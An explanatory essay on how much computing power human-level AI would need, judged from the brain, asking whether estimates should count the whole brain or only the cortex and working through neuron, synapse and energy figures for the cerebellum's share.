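# Which brain regions count toward the compute needed for human-level AI

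## What is counted when someone estimates the brain's compute?

Researchers estimating how much computing power human-level AI would need often start from the human brain, because it is the one system that already performs at that level. They usually count its cells or the connections between them, estimate how much computing power each one would require, and multiply the two figures. In the classic forecasts of this kind, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil predicted when available hardware would match the brain. Later forecasters have instead used such figures as a starting point for estimating how much computation it would take to train an AI system.

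Most published estimates of the brain's compute cover the whole brain. But its parts differ in structure and, as far as anyone can tell, in function. It is an open question whether the total should include every part or only the neocortex (the folded outer sheet that most people associate with thought) and the structures that work with it.

The usual unit is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. For scale, a V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, could perform up to 1e14 FLOP/s.

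FLOP/s measures processing speed, but a computer also has to store information and move it around. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, name memory and the links between processors, not raw processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating a mammalian brain. The brain-derived figure also describes running a finished system, and training one takes far more computation. For example, the image-recognition network ResNet-152 uses about 1e10 operations to classify a picture and took about 1e19 to train.

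### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell specialised to send and receive signals. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, usually rounded to 100 billion (1e11) in compute estimates. Branches called dendrites collect incoming signals, and a long fibre called the axon carries outgoing ones. The axon splits at its far end and meets other cells at junctions called synapses. An average neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, which puts the brain's total at 1e14 to 1e15, though this total is less certain than the neuron count.

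When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the cell fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike down its axon. At a synapse, the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that push the next cell's voltage slightly up or down. The expected size of that push is the synaptic weight, and much of what neuroscientists mean by learning is change in these weights. Because one axon has many endings, a single spike arrives at many synapses. The most common kind of estimate counts these arrivals, each of which is called a "spike through a synapse".

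### Counting signals at synapses

The standard reference is Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long study for the funder Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. It is still in use: *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) simply defers to its preferred figure of 1e15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith compared several methods and put most weight on what he calls the mechanistic one, which adds up the computation needed to reproduce the brain's signalling at whatever level of detail its performance depends on. (A functional estimate, by contrast, takes the compute needed to do one region's job and scales it up to the whole brain.)

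The core of a mechanistic estimate is a product of three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × average spikes per second × FLOPs per spike through a synapse

Carlsmith uses a range of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second.

The firing rate is the least obvious of these inputs. Many earlier estimates used 10 or even 100 spikes per second. Neurons can fire that fast, but they cannot all do so for long, because spikes use energy. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who estimated from the energy supply that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes per second. His estimate rose to only 0.94 when he chose every assumption to minimise the energy used per spike. Electrode recordings often suggest higher rates, but they may favour the most active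 cells and miss the many that hardly fire.

Carlsmith applies his range to the whole brain, but Lennie's averages are for the cortex, and other tissue may behave differently. One paper Carlsmith cites on nearly silent neurons lists Purkinje cells, the large neurons that carry the output of the cerebellum's outer layer, among the exceptions.

In the simplest model, reproducing one arriving spike takes one operation, because the spike's main effect is to add the synaptic weight to the next cell's voltage. At real synapses, this effect rises and decays over several milliseconds, and one published estimate that includes this comes to 40 operations per spike. Carlsmith sets his upper figure at 100 to cover that and leave a margin. The estimate for signals at synapses then runs from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. At one operation per spike, the upper end would be 1e15.

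Learning gets a similar allowance. Some changes, such as the growth of new connections, are so slow and rare that they would add almost nothing to the total. Simple rules for adjusting a synaptic weight take perhaps 3 to 5 operations per update, and the standard training method for artificial networks roughly doubles the compute needed to run one. A ceiling of 100 operations per spike through a synapse covers these and some more elaborate proposals. Carlsmith also considers signals outside the standard picture, including slow-acting chemicals that diffuse through the tissue and signals from the brain's non-neuronal cells. He guesses that they matter to what the brain does but add little to the total.

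### Counting neurons by the time-step

A neuron also has to "decide" whether to fire, and for this Carlsmith uses a different rule. He charges a fixed cost for every neuron at every step of simulated time, whether or not anything happens in that step. A widely used simplified neuron model, published by Eugene Izhikevich, takes 13 operations per millisecond. The sum is then

13 FLOPs × 1,000 milliseconds per second × 1e11 neurons ≈ 1e15 FLOP/s

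Updating neurons takes a significant share of the compute in a brain simulation, even though synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of a thousand or more. A simulation with one-millisecond steps updates each neuron 1,000 times a second, while the average synapse receives a spike once a second or less, so the total numbers of neuron updates and synaptic events are roughly equal.

The result depends heavily on the neuron model:

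| Model of a neuron's firing | FLOPs per step | Length of step | Total for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 ms | 1e13 FLOP/s |
| Izhikevich's simplified neuron | 13 | 1 ms | about 1e15 FLOP/s |
| Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic model of the currents through the cell membrane | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 1e17 FLOP/s |
| Seven-layer network that imitates one detailed cortical neuron | 1e7 | 1 ms | about 1e21 FLOP/s |

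Carlsmith uses the first three rows as his low, middle and high cases, so his estimate for firing decisions also comes out at 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He regards the last row as interesting but weak evidence, since the researchers who built the network thought that a smaller one might do the same job. The last row also bears on the choice of regions, because its total assigns every neuron in the brain the compute that the network uses to imitate a large cortical cell, although most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum and most of those are tiny.

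Estimates of the brain's compute use two counting rules. One assigns compute to each spike through a synapse, and the other assigns it to each neuron at each time-step. The two rules give totals in the same range for the whole brain, but they will weight regions differently because the number of synapses per neuron varies between regions.

### How firm the range is

Carlsmith's overall range is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He thinks 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed. He acknowledges that his "low" and "high" settings are neither principled nor fully independent of each other.

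The range could be too low. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond, rather than only when a spike arrived, would need 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s even at one operation per update. The range could also be far too high, which Carlsmith illustrates with the V100 chip. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one operation for each of its 20 billion transistors at each of its billion clock ticks per second and get 2e19 FLOP/s, 200,000 times its real capacity of about 1e14. Counting every neuron could similarly overstate the brain's compute, because groups of neurons may carry the same signal.

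Any such number also can't show the minimum compute needed. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter summary, compares the exercise to planning a brick bridge when only one other bridge exists. A builder who counts the old bridge's bricks learns that this many is enough, but not whether fewer would do.

Later writers have not settled on one number. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 1e16 FLOP/s, gives 1e15 to 1e17 as the range in the literature, and says that the question has no canonical answer. It also assigns 1e14 to 1e15 synapses to the cortex, the same range Carlsmith uses for the entire brain, and uses that range to estimate the memory of "the brain". Estimates this imprecise make it easy to substitute a figure for the cortex for one for the whole brain, or the reverse, without anyone noticing.

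### The parts of the brain

The neocortex, or "the cortex" for short, is a sheet a few millimetres thick that covers the two cerebral hemispheres and folds to fit inside the skull. Some areas, such as the visual areas at the back of the head, deal mainly with one sense, and others send commands for movement. The rest is association cortex, which, according to textbooks, is responsible for much of language, planning and reasoning.

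The thalamus lies beneath the cortex, near the centre of the brain. Almost all information from the senses (smell is the exception) passes through it on the way to the cortex. The cortex also sends many fibres back to the thalamus, and some signals travel through the thalamus from one cortical area to another, so the common textbook description of it as a relay station is somewhat incomplete.

The basal ganglia are clusters of neurons deep in the hemispheres. They are commonly thought to help select one action from several and form habits from rewarded actions. Parkinson's disease, which makes movement slow and hard to start, disrupts them. The hippocampus, a curled strip on the inner side of each temporal lobe, is best known for forming new memories of events and for navigation. Anatomists class it as an older kind of cortex, not neocortex, so "cortex only" can mean slightly different things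 depending on whether an estimate includes it.

The brainstem connects the rest of the brain to the spinal cord. It keeps breathing and heartbeat going, helps control sleep and waking, and contains small groups of cells that send chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin across much of the brain. The hypothalamus, just above it, regulates hunger, body temperature and hormones.

The cerebellum sits at the back of the brain, under the hemispheres. Its traditional role is to coordinate and time movements, and people with damage to it can still move, but clumsily. Although it is compact, it holds about four fifths of the brain's neurons, so it matters a great deal to compute estimates based on neuron counts.

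These descriptions are loose conventions. Carlsmith notes that neuroscientists do not know what task most neural circuits perform, especially circuits far from the senses and muscles. The parts also do not work in isolation, since the cortex sends signals to the basal ganglia and cerebellum, and both send signals back to it through the thalamus.

### Whole brain or part of it

Both counting rules are sums in disguise. The whole-brain total is the cortex's share plus the cerebellum's share plus everyone else's, and each share has its own number of cells and synapses and its own firing rate:

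total FLOP/s = sum over regions of (synapses × average spikes per second × FLOPs per spike through a synapse)

An estimate that uses one synapse count and one average firing rate for the whole brain includes every region, often without an argument for doing so. Leaving out a region lowers the total by an amount that depends on the region and on how compute is counted. For example, a region with many neurons but few synapses per neuron contributes a lot if compute is counted per neuron, but less if it is counted per spike at a synapse.

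Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts disagree on fundamental questions about emulating a brain, which means reproducing its internal workings in software. One of these questions is whether regions such as the cortex or the cerebellum can be isolated. An estimate for AI has more freedom to leave regions out, because it needs only the brain's abilities and not its inner workings. Under the heading "Do we need the whole brain?", Carlsmith wrote that some tasks do not require all of it. He still counted the whole brain in his total because he wanted a budget large enough for any cognitive task a human brain can perform.

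## Human-level at which tasks, and what makes a region count?

Which brain regions count depends partly on which tasks "human-level" covers, and people do not always mean the same ones. An AI that only writes and reasons might not need an equivalent of the brain processing that keeps a person upright on a bicycle, but an AI that has to do everything a person can do would.

### Definitions with and without physical skill

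Carlsmith's standard is broad, covering any cognitive task the human brain can perform. He defines a task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs. His three examples all involve reading and writing. The first is to read a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, write code that solves it. The second is to read a random paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and, within a week, review it as well as an average peer reviewer would. The third is to get a perfect score in six hours on new problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students.

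The definition extends beyond desk work like these examples. Carlsmith does not say exactly which tasks are "cognitive", but where a task also needs a body, he still wants enough compute to replace the brain's part in it. He suggests that neurosurgery and calligraphy may rely crucially on the cerebellum, and treats that as a reason to keep the cerebellum in the total.

Other definitions leave such skills out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with broad human-level ability. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent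 human labour. The cost limit makes compute part of the definition, since a system that met the performance standard would still fail if the compute needed to run it were too expensive.

"Non-physical" clearly excludes moving things around, but it doesn't obviously exclude seeing and hearing, because an architect has to read drawings and an interpreter has to follow speech.

A pair of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus differ on exactly this point. An early version of the easier one, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, asks for a single system that can do four things:

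- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns make sense only to a reader with some common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

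None of this requires a robot, although the exam and the game both require vision, and the game also requires well-timed moves.

The harder question includes a two-hour conversation in which participants can send images and audio files, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold. It also includes a robotic assembly task. Under the criteria that the researcher Andy Matuschak quotes in his notes, the system must be able to report its progress and identify objects while assembling a model. Any compute estimate for this version of AGI has to include controlling movement.

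Well-known definitions differ in how much physical skill they require. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has collected several. One from 1997 describes systems that rival the brain "in complexity and speed" and are usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations, which must include much physical work. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so how much physical skill it requires depends on how much of that work is manual. A 2023 scale from Google DeepMind covers non-physical tasks, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes human cognitive abilities as the standard to match.

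### Four ways a region can count

Even with the tasks fixed, people can mean different things when they say that a task "uses" a brain region:

- The region is active while the person does the task.
- Damage to the region in an adult makes the person worse at the task.
- The person needed the region in order to learn the task.
- The region performs a function that any system doing the task, including an AI, would have to spend compute on.

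These can give different answers for the same region. Suppose someone is sitting a written mathematics exam. The table gives rough textbook answers for four parts of the candidate's brain.

| Part of the brain | Active during the exam? | Would adult damage hurt the result? | Needed to learn the mathematics? | Would an AI need its function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing centres in the brainstem | Yes | Yes, fatally | Yes, to stay alive | No |
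| Primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex | Yes | Yes, if the candidate has to read the paper | No, since blind people learn mathematics | Only if the questions arrive as images |
| Hippocampus | Probably | Less so for methods learned years ago | Probably, at least for remembering lessons | Only if it has to learn or remember things as it works |
| Association cortex involved in reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

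Activity is the weakest evidence of the four. Nearly all of the brain is active all of the time, so brain-imaging studies usually look for regions that are more active during the task than during a comparison task. Even then, the extra activity might come from moving the pen or worrying about running out of time. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which the same neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice carried signals about both the pictures the mice were looking at and their spontaneous movements. A recording from those neurons during a visual task would include a lot of activity unrelated to vision.

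Damage is better evidence, because it shows what happens without the region. But it can make a region seem more or less important than it is. A candidate who loses the primary visual cortex can't read the questions, yet might solve them if someone read them aloud. And if performance doesn't drop after damage, other tissue may have taken over the region's work, which an AI would still need compute to do.

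A region can matter for learning without being needed afterwards. An adult who loses the hippocampus may still be able to do algebra learned in school but will struggle to remember a lesson from that morning. An AI that stops learning once its training ends might well need an equivalent of the hippocampus during training but might not need one afterwards. Some tasks also require learning while they are being done. For example, a reviewer with a week to assess a paper has to remember on Friday what they read in the methods section on Monday.

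A compute estimate depends on the last column, which covers what an AI would have to do. Brain scans and studies of patients provide only indirect evidence about this. An AI that needs a region's function may still not need as much compute as the region uses. For example, a pocket calculator does long multiplication with a tiny fraction of the hardware that a person uses.

### The argument for counting only a fraction

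The case for leaving regions out goes roughly like this:

1. The tasks that matter are cognitive.
2. Some regions of the brain do not contribute to those tasks.
3. An estimate can subtract those regions' compute from the whole-brain total.

If all three are true, whole-brain estimates are too high for the kind of AI most people are asking about. Carlsmith partly agrees. He expects some tasks not to need the whole brain, and accepts that these may include ones AI developers care about, such as language processing, scientific reasoning and modelling other people. But he doubts that the total should come down.

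His main objection is to restricting the tasks to cognitive ones, at least if "cognitive" excludes skilled movement, which the harder Metaculus question also requires. Someone could fairly reply that an AI that did all the world's research and programming would matter enormously even if it couldn't hold a pen. An estimate for that system seems reasonable, as long as it isn't presented as an estimate for everything humans can do.

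It is hard to show that a brain region does not contribute, because the claim has to hold for every task on the list. The Forecasting Research Institute includes every mainly non-physical occupation, so a region that programmers and accountants might not need would still count if it helped interpreters keep up with rapid speech.

It is also unclear how neatly the brain divides by task. Several experts told Carlsmith that the traditional picture of each region specialising in a particular job is inaccurate. In another experiment he cites, a mouse's primary visual cortex responded differently to identical sights depending on where the mouse thought it was in a virtual maze. If location signals reach even the first visual area of the cortex, labelling a region "visual" or "motor" does not show that it can do nothing else.

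Carlsmith also argues from evolution that it would be surprising if large parts of the brain that use a lot of resources were strictly unnecessary. This seems a good reason to believe that such regions do something useful, but a much weaker reason to believe that they help with mathematics. Natural selection favoured brains that helped animals walk, throw and find food, as well as think.

Subtracting a region's compute from the brain's total assumes that the remaining regions would need no more compute without it. If the cortex would have to do more computation to compensate, subtracting the region's full share overstates the reduction.

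Excluding brain regions may not lower the compute estimate much. A tenfold reduction would require excluding regions that account for nine tenths of the compute. Even if compute were proportional to neuron count, removing the cerebellum, which has four fifths of the brain's neurons, would lower an estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s to 2e14, a factor of five. Carlsmith thinks such reductions are unlikely to reach a factor of ten. A small reduction would make the argument for excluding regions less important, but would not show that it is wrong.

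### Enough compute and the least possible compute

Carlsmith wants an amount of compute that would be enough, so his total can include regions that many tasks don't need. If the old bridge in his brick analogy had an ornamental parapet, the full brick count would still be enough for a new bridge, but a builder who wanted to order fewer would have to know that the parapet doesn't support the bridge.

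Leaving out a brain region similarly assumes that a smaller compute budget would also be enough. That assumption needs extra evidence about what the region does. Even with that evidence, the smaller budget may not be the minimum.

Counting every brain region is the cautious choice only for someone who wants to avoid having too little compute. For a forecaster, an estimate that is too large can make human-level AI look further off than it is. Carlsmith says that perhaps the most relevant quantity for forecasting is the compute that the first human-built systems to do these tasks will use. That could be more than the estimate for the brain, if the first designs are inefficient, or less.

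#### The largest need, not the sum

A budget for many tasks might sound as if it should add up the compute for each one. It only has to cover the most demanding:

sufficient FLOP/s = largest FLOP/s needed for any single task in the set

Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewing a paper takes 5 units of compute in the cortex and 1 in the structures beneath it, while calligraphy takes 4 in the cortex, 3 in the cerebellum and 1 beneath the cortex. The two tasks need 6 and 8 units, but the same hardware can do them at different times, so the budget for both is 8, not 14. Dropping calligraphy lowers the budget to 6, unless some purely mental task also needs 8 units, in which case the budget stays at 8.

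Removing physical tasks from the definition of human-level AI lowers the compute required only if the most demanding task was a physical one. This is difficult to check because nobody has ranked human tasks by the compute they need.

Compute needs do add up when someone does several things at once. A surgeon who explains an operation to students while performing it is using the systems for speech and fine movement together. Carlsmith expects that one could construct tasks that require most of the brain, and combining activities like this seems an easy way to do it. But a definition of human-level AI may not include such combinations. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, for example, would exclude the surgeon's hand movements.

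Definitions that cover many professions differ on whether a single system must be able to do all the work. Carlsmith says his budget need not be enough for a "superbrain", trained and ready to do anything that any human can do. It has to cover the physicist's work and the novelist's work, but one brain does not have to contain both people's training. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is closer to the superbrain, because it requires a single system to beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which no individual human does.

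If the system works on one job at a time, the rule about the largest need still applies to its processing, but not to its storage, because it has to keep what it knows about law while it is practising accountancy. In many artificial neural networks, though, every stored weight takes part in every calculation, so extra knowledge also requires extra compute. The Institute's definition includes less physical skill than Carlsmith's but requires more breadth.

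#### Could the brain be close to the minimum?

This leaves open how much more compute the brain uses than the tasks require. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*, notes from conversations in 2019 and 2020, reports that Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, thought the gap might be fairly small for a wide enough set of tasks. The set would have to include a sufficiently broad range of what humans can do, and the AI would have to do it about as well across the full range of inputs a brain could face. He reasoned that the brain would then be likely to perform at least one of the tasks with a method that is close to the most efficient possible and uses a substantial portion of the brain's resources.

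One of his examples is a computer from the 1960s. He expects that many of the algorithms it ran, such as those for sorting lists, were close to the best possible, so a modern programmer could not make them much more efficient. His other example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with n true-or-false variables can be made true by some combination of their values. The crude method is to try all 2^n combinations, which is about a billion for thirty variables. Clever methods are much faster on many formulas, but computer scientists broadly agree that on some formulas no method does much better than the crude one. Similarly, the brain might be inefficient at most tasks but still have a method that is hard to beat on a few tasks, or on a few difficult inputs.

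If Christiano is right, the brain's resources are evidence about the minimum compute needed as well as about how much would be enough. He also expects the estimate to be about the same whether the AI has to work in a brain-like way or can use any method. Carlsmith reports the idea without investigating it. The examples from computer science make it plausible, but they don't show that any particular human task meets both conditions.

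Christiano's argument is also of limited help in choosing regions. The task that uses the brain so efficiently could be one that a definition of AGI leaves out, such as catching a ball on uneven ground. His argument relies on a large set of tasks, so it weakens as the definition includes fewer of them. He also uses "close to" the most efficient method to mean within a factor of 10 to 100. Even if compute follows neuron count, leaving out the cerebellum changes the total by a factor of about five, so the totals with and without it could both fit his claim.

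## How much of the brain's compute is in the cerebellum?

The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only 10% of its mass. Its share of the brain's compute could be near either figure, depending mostly on how granule cells are counted. These tiny neurons make up nearly all of the cerebellum's cells, and each has only about four inputs. Most of the brain's compute is in the cerebellum if every neuron is assigned the same amount, but usually in the cortex if the estimate counts spikes arriving at synapses.

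### Neurons, mass, surface area and energy

The usual neuron counts come from a 2009 study by Azevedo and colleagues, who analysed the brains of four men. They broke up each region in detergent, which destroys cell membranes but leaves the nuclei whole, and counted the nuclei. A stain for NeuN, a protein that most neurons contain, distinguished the neurons' nuclei from those of other cells. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) gives averages of 86 billion neurons in the whole brain, 69 billion in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, which leaves under 1 billion in the rest of the brain.

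"Cortex" here is slightly broader than neocortex. It includes the white matter, the nerve fibres under the cortical sheet, as *All brains are made of this* explains for counts of this kind. It also includes the hippocampus. The cerebellar figure includes the cerebellum's white matter and the clusters of output neurons at its centre. The rest of the brain means the brainstem, the thalamus, the hypothalamus, and the striatum, which is the largest part of the basal ganglia.

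| Measure | Cerebellum | Cerebral cortex | Rest of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 69 billion (80%) | 16 billion (19%) | under 1 billion (1%) |
| Mass | 154 g (10%) | 1,233 g (82%) | about 120 g (8%) |
| Surface area of the folded sheet | 1,590 cm² | 2,038 cm² (neocortex) | does not apply |
| Energy use | about 13% | about 51% | about 36% |

The widely cited total of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. It is an average from only four brains, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count he found used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and averaged 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Age, brain size or differences in dissection might explain the gap, but he finds no good evidence for any of these explanations.

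Estimates of the cerebellum's share of the brain's neurons vary less than estimates of the total. Herculano-Houzel cites an older compilation with 70 billion cerebellar neurons out of 85 billion, or 82%. She also cites separate counts of 101 billion for the cerebellum and 21 to 26 billion for the cortex, which would raise the total above 120 billion but keep the share at about 80%. The share may vary more between individuals. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies in which the number of cortical neurons ranged from 7.2 to 32 billion. If the cerebellum has 69 billion neurons, its share would be 90% at the low end of that range and 68% at the high end.

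Surface area gives a quite different picture from mass, because the cerebellum is a thin sheet with very tight folds. In *The human cerebellum has almost 80% of the surface area of the neocortex* (2020), Sereno, Diedrichsen and colleagues reconstructed this sheet on a computer from a 12-hour scan of one woman's preserved cerebellum, at a resolution of 0.19 mm. When they repeated the reconstruction with 0.5 mm voxels, they measured only half the area. Flattened out, the full sheet would be almost a metre long and about 10 cm wide. Its area was 78% of that of a typical woman's neocortex, compared with 33% for the same ratio in a macaque monkey.

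*Three-Dimensional Digital Reconstruction of the Cerebellar Cortex* reports a somewhat lower ratio for another human brain. In BigBrain, a detailed digital model of one person's brain, the cerebellum has a surface area of 1,945 cm² and the cerebral cortex 2,864 cm², a ratio of 68%. The cerebellum would have 40% to 44% of the two sheets' combined compute if compute were proportional to surface area, but there is no particular reason to think it is. The cerebellum has roughly one-eighth of the neocortex's volume, so it has much less tissue under each square centimetre.

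The energy figures in the table are rougher. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) combined neuron counts with measurements of glucose use in six species, from mice to humans. The average cortical neuron used nearly 20 times as much glucose as the average cerebellar one. Multiplying these per-neuron averages by the human neuron counts gives 60 micromoles of glucose a minute for the cerebellum and 240 for the cortex, out of 468 for the whole brain. The per-neuron figures are averages across species, and the cerebellar one has a standard deviation of about 40%. Lennie separately estimated that the neocortex uses 44% of the brain's energy, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain*.

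Energy use is an imperfect measure of compute, because neurons use energy not only for spikes and synaptic signals but also to maintain the voltage across their membranes when they are silent. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) models this for rats, and estimates that maintaining the resting voltage takes 54% of the signalling energy in the cerebellum's outer layer, against 20% in the cerebral cortex. Each granule cell in the cerebellum has a very long, thin axon, which gives it a lot of membrane to maintain for its size.

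The cerebellum's share is lower when resting energy use is excluded. According to the human figures above, it accounts for 20% of the total energy used by the cerebellum and cortex. If the rat proportions hold in humans, it accounts for only about 13% of the energy the two use for spikes and synapses.

### How granule cells and Purkinje cells connect

Most signals enter the cerebellum along axons called mossy fibres, which form synapses with granule cells. A granule cell's axon rises towards the surface of the cerebellar cortex, then splits in two and runs sideways as a parallel fibre. In rats, the axon is about 4.5 mm long, which is very long for such a small cell.

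The dendrites of each Purkinje cell spread out in a flat fan, and the parallel fibres pass through it at right angles. A fibre can form synapses with many Purkinje cells, each of which receives signals from a huge number of fibres. The Purkinje cells send their output to clusters of neurons at the centre of the cerebellum, which pass signals on to the rest of the brain.

Granule cells and Purkinje cells differ so much in their number of inputs that an average for "a cerebellar neuron" describes neither. Howarth and colleagues use about 4 excitatory inputs for a granule cell, while AI Impacts quotes up to 200,000 synapses for a Purkinje cell.

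### How many synapses does the cerebellum have?

Every synapse has a sending cell and a receiving cell, so the simplest way to avoid counting it twice is to count at the receiving end. The inputs to granule cells come to surprisingly little:

6.9e10 granule cells × 4 inputs ≈ 2.8e11 synapses

(Nearly all of the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons are granule cells, so the full count is close enough.) It would be a mistake to stop there, because the signals that granule cells send arrive at synapses too, mostly on Purkinje cells. Textbook figures for the number of human Purkinje cells are in the tens of millions. Assuming 30 million, a round number, and the full 200,000 inputs each:

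3e7 Purkinje cells × 2e5 inputs = 6e12 synapses

This could easily be too low. Human Purkinje cells are larger than those of rats and mice, and may have more inputs. Another way to estimate the total is to start from the granule cells and ask how many contacts each one makes. Howarth and colleagues give 274 granule cells for every Purkinje cell in the rat. If each rat Purkinje cell has about 200,000 inputs, each granule cell must supply about 730 of them. If human granule cells make as many contacts as that, the total is much higher:

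6.9e10 granule cells × 730 contacts ≈ 5e13 synapses

The human cerebellum seems likely to have between 6e12 and 5e13 contacts between granule cells and Purkinje cells. With 30 million Purkinje cells, the upper figure would mean about 1.7 million inputs each. The lower figure would mean that a human granule cell makes only about 90 contacts with Purkinje cells, far fewer than a rat's. The true total could exceed the upper figure, since human parallel fibres might make more contacts than rat ones. Both figures leave out the cerebellum's less numerous cell types, some of which also receive signals from parallel fibres.

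AI Impacts uses a figure of about 1.4e14 synapses for the neocortex, based on a published figure of 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each. It also quotes an estimate of 1.5e14, based on work by Pakkenberg and colleagues, and two textbook figures of 6e13 and 2.4e14. On these numbers, the cerebellum has between 4% and 36% as many synapses as the neocortex, even though it has more than four times as many neurons. Including the cerebellum would therefore change the synapse count by less than the fourfold difference between the two textbook figures for the neocortex.

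### The trouble with an average number of synapses

The common range of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses for the whole brain comes from multiplying 1e11 neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. *On human nanoscale synaptome* uses the same method but halves the product to avoid counting each synapse twice. The method requires an average over all neurons, so it gives the wrong total if the average comes from the cortex.

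AI Impacts found that Wikipedia had applied the neocortex's average of 7,000 synapses per neuron to all 100 billion neurons in the brain, for a total of 7e14 synapses. The paper that Wikipedia cited gave this average for the neocortex's 20 billion neurons, but the brain also has tens of billions of cerebellar granule cells, which have about four inputs each.

*The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (beren, 2022) starts from the same range of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, but describes it as the range for pyramidal cells, the main large neurons of the cortex. It uses the low end because many neurons are not pyramidal cells.

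The error can be large for a single region. At 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons would have 7e13 to 7e14 synapses in total. The smaller figure exceeds the high estimate of 5e13, and the larger is 14 times that estimate and more than 100 times the low estimate.

The top of the usual range, 1e15 synapses, therefore consists mostly of connections that granule cells don't have. If all 16 billion cortical neurons had 10,000 synapses each, the cortex would have only 1.6e14. The higher textbook figure for the cortex is 2.4e14. Adding 5e13 for the cerebellum and a little for the structures beneath the cortex gives about 3e14, less than a third of the top figure.

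AI Impacts reaches a similar total by assuming that the neocortex's share of the brain's synapses lies between its share of volume, around 80%, and its share of energy use, 44%. Dividing the neocortex's 1.4e14 synapses by those shares gives a total of 1.8e14 to 3.2e14. Neither share is a direct measurement of synapses, and AI Impacts says it knows of no convincing estimates of synaptic density outside the cortex.

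The bottom of the usual range has the opposite problem, because its whole-brain total of 1e14 is less than the 1.4e14 that AI Impacts uses for the neocortex alone.

Taking four fifths off a whole-brain synapse count is an unreliable way to get a cortex-only estimate. Starting from 1e15 gives 2e14, a reasonable figure for the cortex, but only because the subtraction happens to cancel an overcount in the original total. Starting from AI Impacts' lower total of 1.8e14 gives under 4e13, well below every count of cortical synapses mentioned here.

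### The share if every neuron costs the same

Carlsmith's middle case for firing decisions uses 13 operations per neuron per millisecond. Splitting that by region gives:

cerebellum: 13 × 1,000 × 6.9e10 ≈ 9e14 FLOP/s

cerebral cortex: 13 × 1,000 × 1.6e10 ≈ 2e14 FLOP/s

If every neuron needs the same amount of compute, the cerebellum accounts for 80% of the brain's compute because it has 80% of the neurons. Changing the neuron model changes the compute totals but not this share, as long as the same model applies to all neurons.

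Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of one African elephant, three times the human number, with 251 billion of them in the cerebellum. If every neuron needs the same amount of compute, an elephant's brain would need three times the compute of a human's, and about 98% of it would be for the cerebellum. This doesn't prove the equal-compute rule wrong, since nobody knows how much computation an elephant's brain does, but it shows that the rule can give an estimate that depends very little on the cortex.

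Assigning every neuron the same compute is hard to defend when neurons differ this much. A granule cell has about four inputs, while a cortical neuron may have thousands. They also differ in energy use. *Function and energy consumption constrain neuronal biophysics in a canonical computation* compares published figures for the energy that different cells spend on processing their inputs, and a pyramidal cell in the cortex uses about 12 times as much as a granule cell.

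If granule cells need only the simplest model in Carlsmith's range, one operation every 10 milliseconds, and all other neurons still need 13 operations per millisecond, the cerebellum's total falls from 9e14 to about 7e12 FLOP/s, and its share of the brain's compute falls from 80% to about 3%. But 3% is probably too low, because the exact timing of granule-cell spikes may matter, and such a simple model would lose it. A realistic share could be anywhere between 3% and 80%.

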